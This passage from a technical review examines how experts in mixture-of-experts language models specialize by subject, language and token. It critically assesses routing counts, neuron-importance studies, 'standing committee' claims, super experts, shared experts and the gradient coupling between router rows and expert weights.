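The labels cover only an expert's most extreme cases. With even load, an OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens, and 40 snippets of 32 tokens are a tiny part of that. A label can also score well but be wrong about what triggers the expert. One expert was labeled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with an F1 of 0.88. On closer inspection, Herbst and colleagues concluded that it responds to letter patterns, such as "iy" and "az", which are common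 in such names. Most of the low-scoring labels were too narrow. In one case, 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.", so the label was about abbreviations, although the expert also completed "jungle", "Answers" and web addresses.

To check that the labels predict behaviour, they generated 20 new phrases for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the expert's label. Each phrase has a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word that it should make more likely. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer, or at least among the top eight. In 80% of cases, the router did not select an expert on phrases written for other experts.

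The largest-contributor result is informative, but the other two figures are less so. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per layer for each token, so being among the top eight contributors is nearly the same as being selected. An expert picked at random would go unselected 87.5% of the time, so the 80% figure for other experts' phrases is about what one would expect by chance. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but it only adds up each expert's direct contribution to the target. It never removes an expert, so the model might complete "the elephant in the room" just as well without the expert credited with that phrase.

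### Narrow is not the same as non-subject

Their last piece of evidence is the specialization score, which the previous section used for the LaTeX expert. They sort the vocabulary into clusters and let $P_i$ be the distribution of expert $i$'s tokens over those clusters, $Q$ the average of these distributions over the layer's experts, and $M$ the midpoint $\tfrac12(P_i+Q)$. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

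$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

less the random baseline described earlier. To give a sense of scale, an expert whose tokens all fall in one cluster, where that cluster holds a tenth of the layer's average, would score 0.76.

Herbst and colleagues computed the score on a million tokens with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters, for both the tokens experts receive and those they promote. In OLMoE's late layers, the score for promoted tokens rises sharply and is far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They conclude that late experts are narrow task specialists, because a broad subject specialist would already score high with 10 clusters.

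That inference depends on the 10 clusters being broad subjects, and they don't seem to be. The example Herbst and colleagues give is a cluster of word stems, such as "analys" and "correl". Their examples include a cluster of economic vocabulary only at 1,000 clusters. An expert on economics could therefore score low with 10 clusters and high with 1,000, which is the pattern they take as evidence against subject specialists. Splitting clusters also can't lower the raw score, and the random baseline corrects only for small samples. The rise does show that experts are selective within the broad clusters.

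One of their own cases, an OLMoE expert in layer 14, shows that the three descriptions are hard to separate, since all three are accurate. The expert receives mostly ordinary connecting words, such as "and", "of" and "into", in text about role-playing games, and it promotes the jargon of those games ("raid", "spell", "DR" for damage reduction). With 5,000 clusters, it scores 0.102 for tokens received and 0.417 for tokens promoted. Someone counting tokens would call it an expert on function words, someone counting documents would call it an expert on games, and its output suggests the task of completing jargon.

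#### Removing Mixtral's experts

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, disabled many combinations of Mixtral's 256 experts and estimated each expert's Shapley value, the average change in performance from adding that expert to a combination of the others. Averaging over combinations partly accounts for redundancy among experts. The tasks were arithmetic with large numbers, identifying which of five languages a sentence is in, and naming the capitals of 20 countries.

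In the first six layers, the same experts mattered for every task. From the seventh layer on, the same experts mattered for addition, subtraction and multiplication, but largely different ones mattered for languages and for capitals. Removing some experts therefore harms some tasks more than others, even in Mixtral, the model used to support the claim that experts don't specialize by subject. This doesn't contradict the routing counts, since causal specialization doesn't require routing specialization. The results also don't show whether the experts specialize by subject or by token, because arithmetic prompts consist largely of digits, and an expert that handled digits would matter for all three operations.

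### Neurons that belong to a subject

Zhou and colleagues approach the dispute from inside the experts. An expert's output is a sum over its neurons, each of which adds its activation times a fixed vector (a column of $W^{\text{down}}$). The length of what neuron $j$ of expert $i$ adds on token $t$ is therefore the router's weight $p_i(t)$ times the size of the activation $a_{ij}(t)$ times the length of that column. Zhou and colleagues combine these lengths over all the tokens in texts of kind $c$:

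$$I_{ij}(c) = \Big(\sum_{t \in c} \big[p_i(t)\,a_{ij}(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \lVert w_{ij}^{\text{down}} \rVert$$

A neuron counts as important for a kind of text if it is often used on that text and adds a lot when it is used. The study computed importance in six models for nine kinds of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each in free-form and multiple-choice versions, plus free-form code. For each kind, it selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer using 64 documents, then repeated the selection with 64 different documents.

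The two selections for the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their neurons. Selections for different kinds shared 15–24%, and random sets would share about 6%. Format contributes to the gap between same-kind and different-kind overlap, as the previous section described, but the gap was still at least 40 percentage points among free-form texts alone and among multiple-choice texts alone.

#### Experts or neurons?

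Perhaps each subject simply has its own experts, and the neurons come along with them. There is something in this. In five of the six models, the top tenth of experts hold between 64% and 74% of a subject's important neurons (42% in the sixth, Qwen1.5-MoE). Two selections that draw on the same experts will share some neurons by accident. If expert $i$ supplies $c_i$ neurons to one selection and $c_i'$ to the other, each selection has $K$ neurons in total, and each expert has $n$, the expected overlap from picking neurons at random within experts is

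$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{c_i\,c_i'}{n}$$

For Qwen3-30B-A3B this comes to 38%, while the observed figure is 66%. For Qwen1.5-MoE it comes to 18%, while the observed figure is 58%. So the same experts recur, and the same neurons recur within them.

The opposite check compares different subjects. Say an expert supplies 100 neurons to the code selection and 60 to the medicine selection. If its neurons had the same order of importance in both subjects, all 60 would be among the 100. Across whole layers, the overlap between subjects would then be 29–49%, depending on the model. The observed overlap is 15–24%, roughly a third to two thirds of that. So two subjects that share an expert tend to use different neurons inside it.

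#### The same tokens in different subjects

Zhou and colleagues also ran the comparison needed to address the 2024 dispute. They measured importance only at token positions holding vocabulary items that occur in all nine kinds of text, in both sets of documents. Only 6 to 11 items meet this condition (the texts include Chinese as well as English), but they fill 9–16% of all token positions.

The gap between same-kind and different-kind overlap shrank, but 74–91% of it remained, whereas it should have nearly vanished if token identity explained everything. In OLMoE, the overlap between different kinds of text doubled from 24% to 48%, while the overlap within a kind rose from 74% to 86%. Both camps were therefore partly right, since tokens account for a good part of what subjects have in common, and the surrounding text also changes which neurons process a given token. The router can respond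 to context because of hidden states, which a later section covers. This evidence comes from only a handful of very common tokens, though, and rarer words might behave differently.

#### From neurons back to routing

To connect neurons with routing preferences, Zhou and colleagues took the exclusive neurons, which are important for exactly one of the nine kinds of text. An expert is enriched for code, for example, if code's share of the expert's exclusive neurons is significantly larger than its share of the exclusive neurons in the whole layer. If 20 of an expert's 50 exclusive neurons belong to code, and code has 10% of the layer's, the enrichment is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4.

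They then counted, on new documents, how many tokens the router sends to the enriched experts:

| Model | Experts enriched for a kind of text | Their share of that kind's routing | Their share of other kinds' routing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2% | 40.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6% | 30.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4% | 32.1% | 11.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1% | 35.8% | 16.2% |
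| OLMoE | 17.5% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23.3% | 26.5% | 22.9% |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 16% of experts that are enriched for a kind of text get 40% of the routing for that text and about 16% of the routing for everything else, as they would under even load. An expert can therefore prefer a subject and still receive a mix of text. Each expert holds hundreds of neurons, some of which matter for code, some for medicine and some for several subjects. The router sends an expert more of the subjects for which it holds more neurons, but still sends it the others. Counting the expert's tokens by subject will therefore show a preference, even though the tokens look like a jumble when read through. This also fits the finding of Lasy and colleagues, described earlier, that an expert serves a collection of narrow and unrelated features.

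Part of the link comes from how importance is measured. A neuron's importance grows with the number of tokens its expert receives, so an expert that receives many code tokens will tend to have neurons that score as important for code. When Zhou and colleagues divided out the number of tokens, the extra share of routing fell from 4–26 percentage points to 2–15, but it stayed positive in every model. It was smallest in Qwen1.5-MoE, at 4 points before the correction and 2 after, which gives almost no support to the claim that this model's experts specialize by subject.

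#### Deleting a subject's neurons

Zhou and colleagues set the top 10% of neurons for one kind of text to zero in each of six models, then tested the models on matching tasks. With the code neurons zeroed, all six scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests, where the best of them had scored 98% and 92%. Zeroing either set of mathematics neurons reduced scores on grade-school math problems to about 1% or less. Zeroing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points on any task.

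The models clearly depend on these neurons. It is less clear whether only performance on the matching subject depends on them, since each damaged model was run only on the matching tests, and the deleted sets included neurons that other subjects share. The experiment therefore covers only half of the comparison required by the previous section's definition of causal specialization. Within Chinese, the format of the task mattered more than the language for Qwen3.5. Deleting the neurons for free-form Chinese lowered its score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam from 84% to 77%, while deleting those for multiple-choice Chinese lowered it to 37%.

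#### How the division develops

OpenMoE's developers had reported that routing settles early in training. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), and ranked experts by the total importance of their neurons. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's pre-training, the median correlation between rankings was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons. For OpenMoE it was 0.92 and 0.84. Neuron rankings kept changing even when no more than 5% of the load moved between experts.

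Experts look stable partly because the checkpoints being compared are close together. Between the first and last checkpoints of OLMoE's pre-training, the correlation was only 0.43 for experts and 0.34 for neurons. Yet after 20 billion of about five trillion tokens, important neurons already overlapped much more within subjects than between them. The division by subject therefore appears early, but the experts and neurons important to each subject keep changing. They mostly settle after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers.

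### Languages

Comparing languages tests the token account more cleanly than comparing subjects, because texts in different scripts share few tokens even when they cover the same material. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, studied Qwen3-30B-A3B using reading passages that vary little in subject across languages. For each layer, they computed the frequency $p_i^{(\ell)}$ with which the router selects expert $i$ for tokens of language $\ell$, and compared languages by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these frequencies.

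Related languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian, had similar routing. Token identity could explain this, since they share a script and many word fragments. But English, Chinese and Arabic also used similar experts in the middle layers, and their routing diverged towards the first and last layers. A router that relied on token identity would send them to different experts in every layer.

Chen and colleagues call an expert exclusive to a language if that language dominates its use:

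$$\frac{p_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} p_i^{(\ell')}} > \theta$$

for a chosen threshold $\theta$. Exclusive experts are common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle. To see what they do, Chen and colleagues barred the router from choosing them and gave the model mathematics problems in each language. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Language of the problem, and of the barred experts | None barred | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
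| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 |

Barring another language's experts lowered performance by about one point or less on average, so for Swahili and Bengali this is causal specialization in the full sense. In a Chinese example, the model misinterpreted the question without the early experts and mixed languages in its answer without the late ones. The small effects in the middle layers are harder to interpret because there were few exclusive experts there to bar, and the same is true of the small effects for German. English and Chinese have the most exclusive experts, yet barring the English ones barely lowered performance in English. Other experts can evidently replace them, which is not the case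 for Swahili.

The division by language also depends on the model's training data. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English translations of the same talks. Its language specificity index is the router's average probability for an expert on Hebrew text minus the average on English text, divided by the sum of the two. An expert counts as shared if the index lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so neither language's probability is more than about 22% above the other's. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 56 of 128 experts were shared, 28 leaned towards Hebrew and 44 towards English. After further training on text that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, 87 were shared. In an NVIDIA model of similar size, the number of shared experts rose from 94 to 127.

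These counts probably understate the division by language. Bar Joseph and colleagues average the index over layers for each expert number, but experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated. Strong preferences for Hebrew in some layers and English in others therefore cancel out, and the "expert" counts as shared. The change within each model is more reliable than the totals because the averaging is the same before and after. This change suggests that separate experts for a language are partly a sign that the model has seen little of it. Bar Joseph and colleagues suspect that the experts go on to specialize in features both languages share, such as syntax or meaning, which their index can't detect.

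### Sketches

With images, researchers can impose human categories on the router and see whether they help. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) used 350,000 small sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. A shared encoder compresses each sketch to 32 numbers, and a router uses those numbers to choose one of several small decoders (the experts), which redraws the sketch from them. They let one version of the network learn its own routing and trained the other to send each class of sketch to its own decoder.

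The version without labels redrew the sketches more accurately, with an error of about 15.7 against 16.6. However, it had seven experts and the other version had five, so some of the advantage may come from the extra decoders. Nikolic and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could recover a sketch's expert from the 32 numbers 93% of the time, but its class only 85% of the time. They take this to mean that the learned groups are more natural, but the router chooses the expert from those same 32 numbers, so the expert should be easier to recover anyway.

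The inputs each expert received are more informative than either figure. The learned groups mostly followed the classes, but cats drawn as a bare face went to an expert for faces. A version with 23 active experts split pencils among experts for horizontal, vertical and slanted ones. Knowing a pencil's angle helps in redrawing it, and the label "pencil" doesn't include that angle.

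## Experts that serve every subject

In Mixtral's first six layers, the same experts mattered for arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capitals. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that such sharing is typical. In their view, a "standing committee" of a few routed experts in each layer does most of the processing for every subject, while the remaining experts add specialist knowledge.

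They studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which also has two shared experts. They took the text from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and merged its 57 subjects into nine groups, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. They found high agreement between the groups, but much of it may be due to where in the prompt they looked.

### How the committee is selected

The procedure for each layer is:

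1. Run every question through the model and record the router's weights over all the experts, by default only at the last token of the prompt.
2. Average these weights within each subject group, so that every expert has a score for every group.
3. Keep a group only if its questions have distinctive routing, closer to one another's than to that of other groups.
4. Rank the experts within each group by score. Experts outside the top $k$ all get rank $k+1$.
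5. Shortlist the experts that reach the top $k$ in more than 80% of the groups (with nine groups, at least eight).
6. Compute each shortlisted expert's average rank across groups, and the variance of its rank. It joins the committee unless another expert does at least as well on both and better on one.

Step 6 can produce a small committee no matter how many experts share the work. Suppose the same eight experts fill the top eight places in every group, always in the same order. The first has an average rank of 1 and a variance of 0, and no other expert can match both, so the committee has one member. Something like this happens in OLMoE's first layer, where expert 49 ranks first in all nine groups and is the only committee member, with 21.5% of the routing weight.

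Wang and colleagues emphasize committees of two to five experts that hold up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight. But in their full results, committees have one to five members and hold more than half of the weight in only 15 of the 90 layers (10 of 26 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 of 48 in Qwen3 and none in OLMoE).

Even the large shares mostly reflect how many experts are on the committee. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same six experts fill the top six places in all nine groups, and four of them pass step 6. These four hold 66.3% of the weight, close to the 66.7% that any four would hold if all six had equal weight.

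For this layer, Wang and colleagues also report a ratio of 29.5. It compares the average committee member with the average non-member:

$$\frac{0.663/4}{0.337/60} \approx 29.5$$

Most of the 60 non-members receive almost no weight, because the model runs only six routed experts per token. If four of those six were committee members and all six had equal weight, the average member would receive 30 times as much weight as the average non-member. Each member has 10.6 times the even share of 1/64, and the committee has about twice as much weight as all the other experts combined.

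### Overlap and concentration

The better evidence for a common core is the overlap between subject groups. If $A$ and $B$ are the top-$k$ experts for two groups, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. It averages about 0.87 in all three models. With eight experts per set, this means that two groups typically share between seven and eight of them, whereas two random sets of 8 from 64 would share one.

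The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, describes how unevenly the routing weight falls on the experts. With $c_i$ for expert $i$'s weight averaged over all groups,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |c_i - c_j|}{2E \sum_i c_i}$$

where $E$ is the number of routed experts. Equal use gives 0. Now suppose that one set of $k$ experts takes all the weight in equal parts. There are $2k(E-k)$ ordered pairs with one expert inside the set and one outside, and the two weights in each pair differ by $1/k$, so $G = 1 - k/E$.

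| Model | Experts chosen | Mean Jaccard | Gini | $1 - k/E$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.867 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The observed values are barely above $1 - k/E$, the coefficient for a single fixed set of $k$ experts with equal weights. Wang and colleagues note that the coefficient is highest in the model with the most experts, and suggest that larger pools make a few experts more dominant. But $1 - k/E$ also rises when the pool grows and $k$ stays the same. Unlike the overlap result, the Gini coefficient implies that individual questions, and not just the group averages, mostly lead to the same experts.

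#### The last token

All these figures come from a single position in the prompt. A multiple-choice prompt usually ends with the options and a cue for the answer, whatever the subject, and the model's task at that point is always to pick a letter. Routing there should therefore be similar across subjects, even if routing for the question itself depended heavily on its subject.

The same pattern can't hold for all tokens unless load balancing has failed. If eight of OLMoE's 64 experts shared nearly all tokens equally, each would carry about eight times the average load, and MaxVio would be close to its maximum of 7. Zhou and colleagues did count every token in versions of two of the same models, and found clear subject preferences.

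Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick observed that routing shifts once a model starts writing its answer, so routing at the end of a prompt may also be a poor guide to the routing that follows.

*The Illusion of Specialization* looks at other tokens in one case study, which counts a token as stably linked to an expert if it repeatedly activates that expert in at least three subject groups. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" have stable links to committee members, while chemical symbols and financial jargon rarely have stable links to any expert. The authors infer that the committee handles reasoning and syntax and leaves subject knowledge to other experts. But the three-group rule itself makes this result likely, because a term that occurs mainly in chemistry can't meet it even if one expert processes every occurrence.

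#### Ordinary web text

To check that the committees don't depend on the exam format, Wang and colleagues repeated the selection on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages. Here the four groups are sets of languages, such as European and Asian, and the only model is DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Committees again have one to four members, so a shared exam format can't be the whole explanation. They are weaker, however. In the 14 layers reported, they hold between 12% and 66% of the weight, and more than half in only three. (The ratios reported for this test are unreliable. Only two of the 14 agree with the weights beside them, and one expert with 12.43% of the weight should have a ratio of 8.9, not 18.94.)

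The members are also mostly different. Of the 28 experts on the web-text committees, only eight are on the exam committees for the same layers. Chance would give about one, so there is some common core, but most experts that serve all nine exam subjects do not serve all four language groups. Part of the turnover may come from the selection rule, which is sensitive to small changes. When Wang and colleagues reduced the number of active experts in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the original committee members remained. Still, a committee that changes with the type of text is partly specialized for that type. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice text has its own important neurons.

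### Masking the committee

A causal test could show whether the committee matters regardless of how often the router picks it. Wang and colleagues suppressed the committee's routing weights in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and gave the model MMLU questions:

| Layer masked | Committee members | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
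| None | – | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 3 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 2 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

These are very large effects for one to three experts in a single layer, but the damage looks more like a failure to produce answers properly than a loss of reasoning or knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. With the layer-26 committee masked, the model was right on only about 5% of the questions it answered.

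Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a control that removed other experts. The useful control would remove non-committee experts that carry as much weight on the same prompts, because removing an expert that the model hardly uses should do little harm anyway. The scores also pool all the subjects, but evidence that a committee serves every subject would need to show similar harm in each one.

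### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, did include random controls, and found that models depend disproportionately on a few experts. They started from massive activations, a few entries in the hidden state that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the rest, and traced these to the outputs of a handful of experts in the early layers. They call an expert "super" if it is in a layer where the massive activations form and its largest output value is both in the top 0.5% for the whole model and more than a tenth of the model's maximum.

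Qwen3-30B-A3B has three such experts out of 6,144. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, while the largest from any other expert is 63.5. Mixtral has one such expert, and DeepSeek-R1 has ten. Within each model, they are the same experts for web text, Chinese exams, mathematics and code, and in both the base and fine-tuned versions.

Su and colleagues skipped these experts whenever the router chose them. In the random control, they skipped the same number of other experts, either anywhere in the model or in the same layers:

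| Model and test | Original | Without super experts | Without random experts, same layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, grade-school math | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, easy science questions | 79.5 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU | 55.0 | 41.8 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning, competition-level math (MATH-500) | 88.0 | 1.4 | 88.0 |

With its super experts removed and reasoning switched on, Qwen3 repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Removing these experts does general harm, but it has little effect on easy science questions. The difference may arise because errors build up when the model has to write a long answer.

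These experts' role has little to do with subject matter. The router gives them exceptionally high scores on the first token of a text. They write huge values into that token's hidden state, and later tokens direct most of their attention to it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The token often has little meaning, but the model's attention is tuned to its presence. Removing Qwen3's three super experts reduced the attention the sink received by about 90% in most layers.

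An expert could do this job while processing very few tokens, so counting tokens would miss it. None of Qwen3's super experts is on the committees in the corresponding layers, which makes sense given that one study found its experts through the first token and the other through the last. (Wang and colleagues describe super experts as unusually active, but the definition concerns the size of their output, not how often the router selects them.)

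### General, domain and driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, try to separate experts that a model uses often from those that strongly affect its output. They tested Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on sentiment analysis, MMLU and grade-school math. For expert $i$ and domain $D$, they compute

$$S_i(D) = (1 - H_i(D))\,A_i(D)$$

where $A_i$ is the share of inputs that activate the expert and $H_i$ is the average of $-p\log p$, with $p$ for the expert's routing weight. The idea is to find domain experts, which the router picks often and with confidence. Experts with roughly equal use across domains are general. Driver experts are those for which a small change in the router's scores most changes the model's predictions.

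General experts accounted for most activations in all three domains, and drivers had the most influence around the middle of the network. These results give some support for a common core, but the domain score separates the groups poorly. With natural logarithms, $-p\log p$ never exceeds 0.37, so the first factor is always at least 0.63 and the score mostly depends on how often the expert is active. An expert that was active on everything would score high in every domain.

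Hu and colleagues then multiplied the chosen experts' router scores by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8. DeepSeek-MoE's math accuracy was 84.6% originally, 81.3% with the domain experts turned down, 75.8% with the drivers turned down, and 86.8% with either group turned up. Turning up the domain experts and turning up the drivers gave identical math scores to four decimal places in all three models, although turning them down did not. If the two groups contained the same experts, their scores should match whether they were turned up or down, so the results may contain an error. This experiment also had no comparison with randomly chosen experts.

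A layer can have both a common core and subject experts. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports evidence of subject experts in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, and uses them to steer routing, which improves performance without retraining.

### Do shared experts free the others?

Shared experts process every token, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn the same common material. It is fairly clear that shared experts learn material every token needs. When Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert in their 2-billion-parameter model and ran an extra routed expert in its place, the prediction error rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which is higher than the 2.060 of an ordinary network with no routing trained on the same data.

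That test shows how much the trained model depends on its shared expert, but it doesn't show that the routed experts are more specialized as a result. To test specialization, Dai and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring routed experts for each token and found that their model's error rose more than that of a conventional model with the same initial error. They concluded that its routed experts were less redundant. However, their model also had many more experts, each much smaller, which could explain the difference instead. Changing the number of shared experts from one to two or four, with the total fixed, barely changed the error (1.808, 1.806 and 1.811).

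*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, between matched models trained with two shared experts and with none, at four sizes from 100 million to 2.4 billion parameters. With six active experts per token, including any shared ones, the models with shared experts did better. This advantage shrank or disappeared as the number of active experts rose to ten. The increase from six to ten lowered perplexity by 0.87 to 2.23 in the models without shared experts. In the models with them, perplexity fell by no more than 0.58, and at two of the sizes it rose slightly.

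To see how much the choice of routed expert mattered, Li and colleagues replaced the learned router with random selection in one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this harmed the model with shared experts much less than the model without them. Between 20% and 50% of the way through training, the harm kept growing in the model without shared experts but hardly grew in the model with them. Li and colleagues conclude that shared experts slow the specialization of routing, which is nearly the opposite of their purpose.

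This doesn't necessarily mean that the routed experts compute more similar functions. If a shared expert already supplies the common part of the answer, sending a token to the wrong routed expert does less harm, however different the routed experts are. Another of their measures has a related problem. It takes the change in a layer's output when a different routed expert runs and divides it by the size of the whole output. A large contribution from the shared experts makes this ratio smaller even if the routed experts differ just as much. Comparing the routed experts' outputs directly would show whether their functions are more similar.

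*ReXMoE* (2025) also gives little sign that shared experts are enough to produce subject specialists. A baseline with a shared expert used its routed experts fairly evenly, and this use varied little across science questions, logic problems and pronoun puzzles. Clear differences between tasks appeared only when the routers could choose from a larger pool of experts. The even use in the baseline is also some evidence against a standing committee.

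### When a common core is a fault

Efficient learning should produce some sharing. All subjects need grammar, and storing it once leaves more room for everything else. The shared Hebrew and English experts that Bar Joseph and colleagues found after bilingual training are probably an example, as is the use of similar experts by unrelated languages in the middle layers. Separating the common part into a shared expert doesn't always help, though. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) analyzes models whose routing is fixed in advance, and finds a benefit when the shared expert is better suited than the routed experts to learning the common part. What remains after removing the common part has to be easier for the routed experts to learn, but the common part itself need not be simple.

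A core is a fault if it makes the other experts useless. A good test is to choose the remaining experts at random. If this barely changes the model's error, those experts either compute much the same thing or contribute too little to matter, and the model hardly benefits from storing their parameters. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this is at least partly true of some early layers with shared experts. The problem seems fixable, because changing how their router explores early in training made the models with shared experts better than those without at every setting they tried.

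Neither heavy use of an expert nor a high Gini coefficient at one position in the prompt is a fault by itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that balancing penalties may waste computation and work against a natural tendency towards centralization, but they did not train models with weaker penalties to test this.

Super experts are a different kind of fault. The other experts still contribute substantially, but a compression method that happens to delete a super expert can ruin the model. Super experts may be avoidable. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, the developers of LongCat-Flash added penalties during pre-training to suppress the massive activations that super experts cause.

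Some cores can also form without anyone designing them and turn out to be unnecessary. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) describes small expert layers that learn to imitate the feed-forward layers of existing language models. By default, these layers sent every token through the same expert, while the other experts specialized strongly in themes and linguistic patterns. Randomly varying the number of active experts during training removed this dependence on a single expert, and the layers imitated the originals about as accurately as before.

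## Why experts diverge during training

The experts in a layer share an architecture and a training objective that has no term rewarding them for being different. They usually start from different random weights, but this alone wouldn't produce one expert for LaTeX brackets and another for patents. Ahrac and colleagues found a reason small differences grow. Whenever the router sends a token to an expert, training changes both the expert and that expert's row in the router along the same direction.

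### One token, two updates

Suppose the router sends a token with hidden state $x$ to expert $i$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y$, so that moving $y$ along $g$ raises the loss fastest. Row $k$ of the matrix $W_i^{\text{up}}$, written $u_k$, affects the output only through its dot product with $x$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_{u_k} L = \delta_k\, x, \qquad \delta_k = p_i\,\big(w_k^{\text{down}}\cdot g\big)\,\sigma\big(w_k^{\text{gate}}\cdot x\big)$$

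where $w_k^{\text{down}}$ is the column that writes neuron $k$'s contribution and $w_k^{\text{gate}}$ is the matching row of the gate matrix. Everything in $\delta_k$ multiplies out to a single number, so the update moves $u_k$ along $x$, either forwards or backwards. The rows of $W_i^{\text{gate}}$ move along $x$ too, by a different amount.

The router's score for the expert is $z_i = r_i \cdot x$, where $r_i$ is row $i$ of the router matrix. Its gradient is therefore also a number times $x$. If the weights $p_i$ come from a softmax over the selected experts, working out the number gives

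$$\nabla_{r_i} L = p_i\; g\cdot\big(E_i(x) - y\big)\; x$$

Gradient descent moves $r_i$ towards $x$ when expert $i$'s output alone would give a lower loss than the blend $y$, and away from $x$ when it would give a higher loss. This is similar to the 1991 rule, which gives an expert a larger share of a case when it does better than the weighted average.

Adding $0.1x$ to $r_i$ raises the score of another token $x'$ by $0.1\,x\cdot x'$. Tokens that resemble $x$ therefore become more likely to go to the same expert, while tokens orthogonal to $x$ are unaffected. Over many steps, the router's row and the expert's input weights both become weighted sums of the hidden states routed to that expert. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

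The derivation has two limits. First, it assumes that the softmax leaves out unselected experts, so their rows receive no gradient from $x$. In models that apply the softmax to all $N$ scores first, every row moves somewhat along $x$. Second, most language models are trained with the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately and so changes the gradient's direction. Ahrac and colleagues acknowledge that under AdamW the shared history makes alignment likely but not guaranteed.

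### Signs of coupling in trained models

If the coupling survives real training, an expert should respond more strongly to tokens that the router scores highly for it. Ahrac and colleagues ran OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 Wikipedia titles. For the last token of each title, they compared the router's score with the lengths of $W_i^{\text{gate}}x$ and $W_i^{\text{up}}x$, which are computed without the score. In all three models, higher scores went with longer vectors within each expert.

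A longer hidden state would raise both quantities even without any coupling. To test whether the pairing of router row and expert matters, Ahrac and colleagues shuffled the pairs in a 1-billion-parameter model they had trained. The correlation was higher for the true pairs than for the shuffled ones.

However, selected experts don't always react more strongly than unselected ones. In OLMoE, the selected experts' gate and up vectors were longer by 0.47 and 0.29 standard deviations on average, and they were longer in every layer. In Qwen3, the gate vectors were longer by 0.17 standard deviations, but the up vectors were slightly shorter. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the up vectors were longer by 0.28 standard deviations, and the gate vectors showed almost no difference.

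Another experiment tested whether experts use the information along their router direction, $r_i$. Working on one layer of OLMoE at a time, Ahrac and colleagues let the router choose experts for each token, then removed the part of each expert's input that lay along $r_i$, leaving the choice and the weights unchanged. For comparison, they removed parts along 32 other directions, built from the same expert's input weights and perpendicular to $r_i$. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median comparison direction. In the remaining layer, the loss fell slightly.

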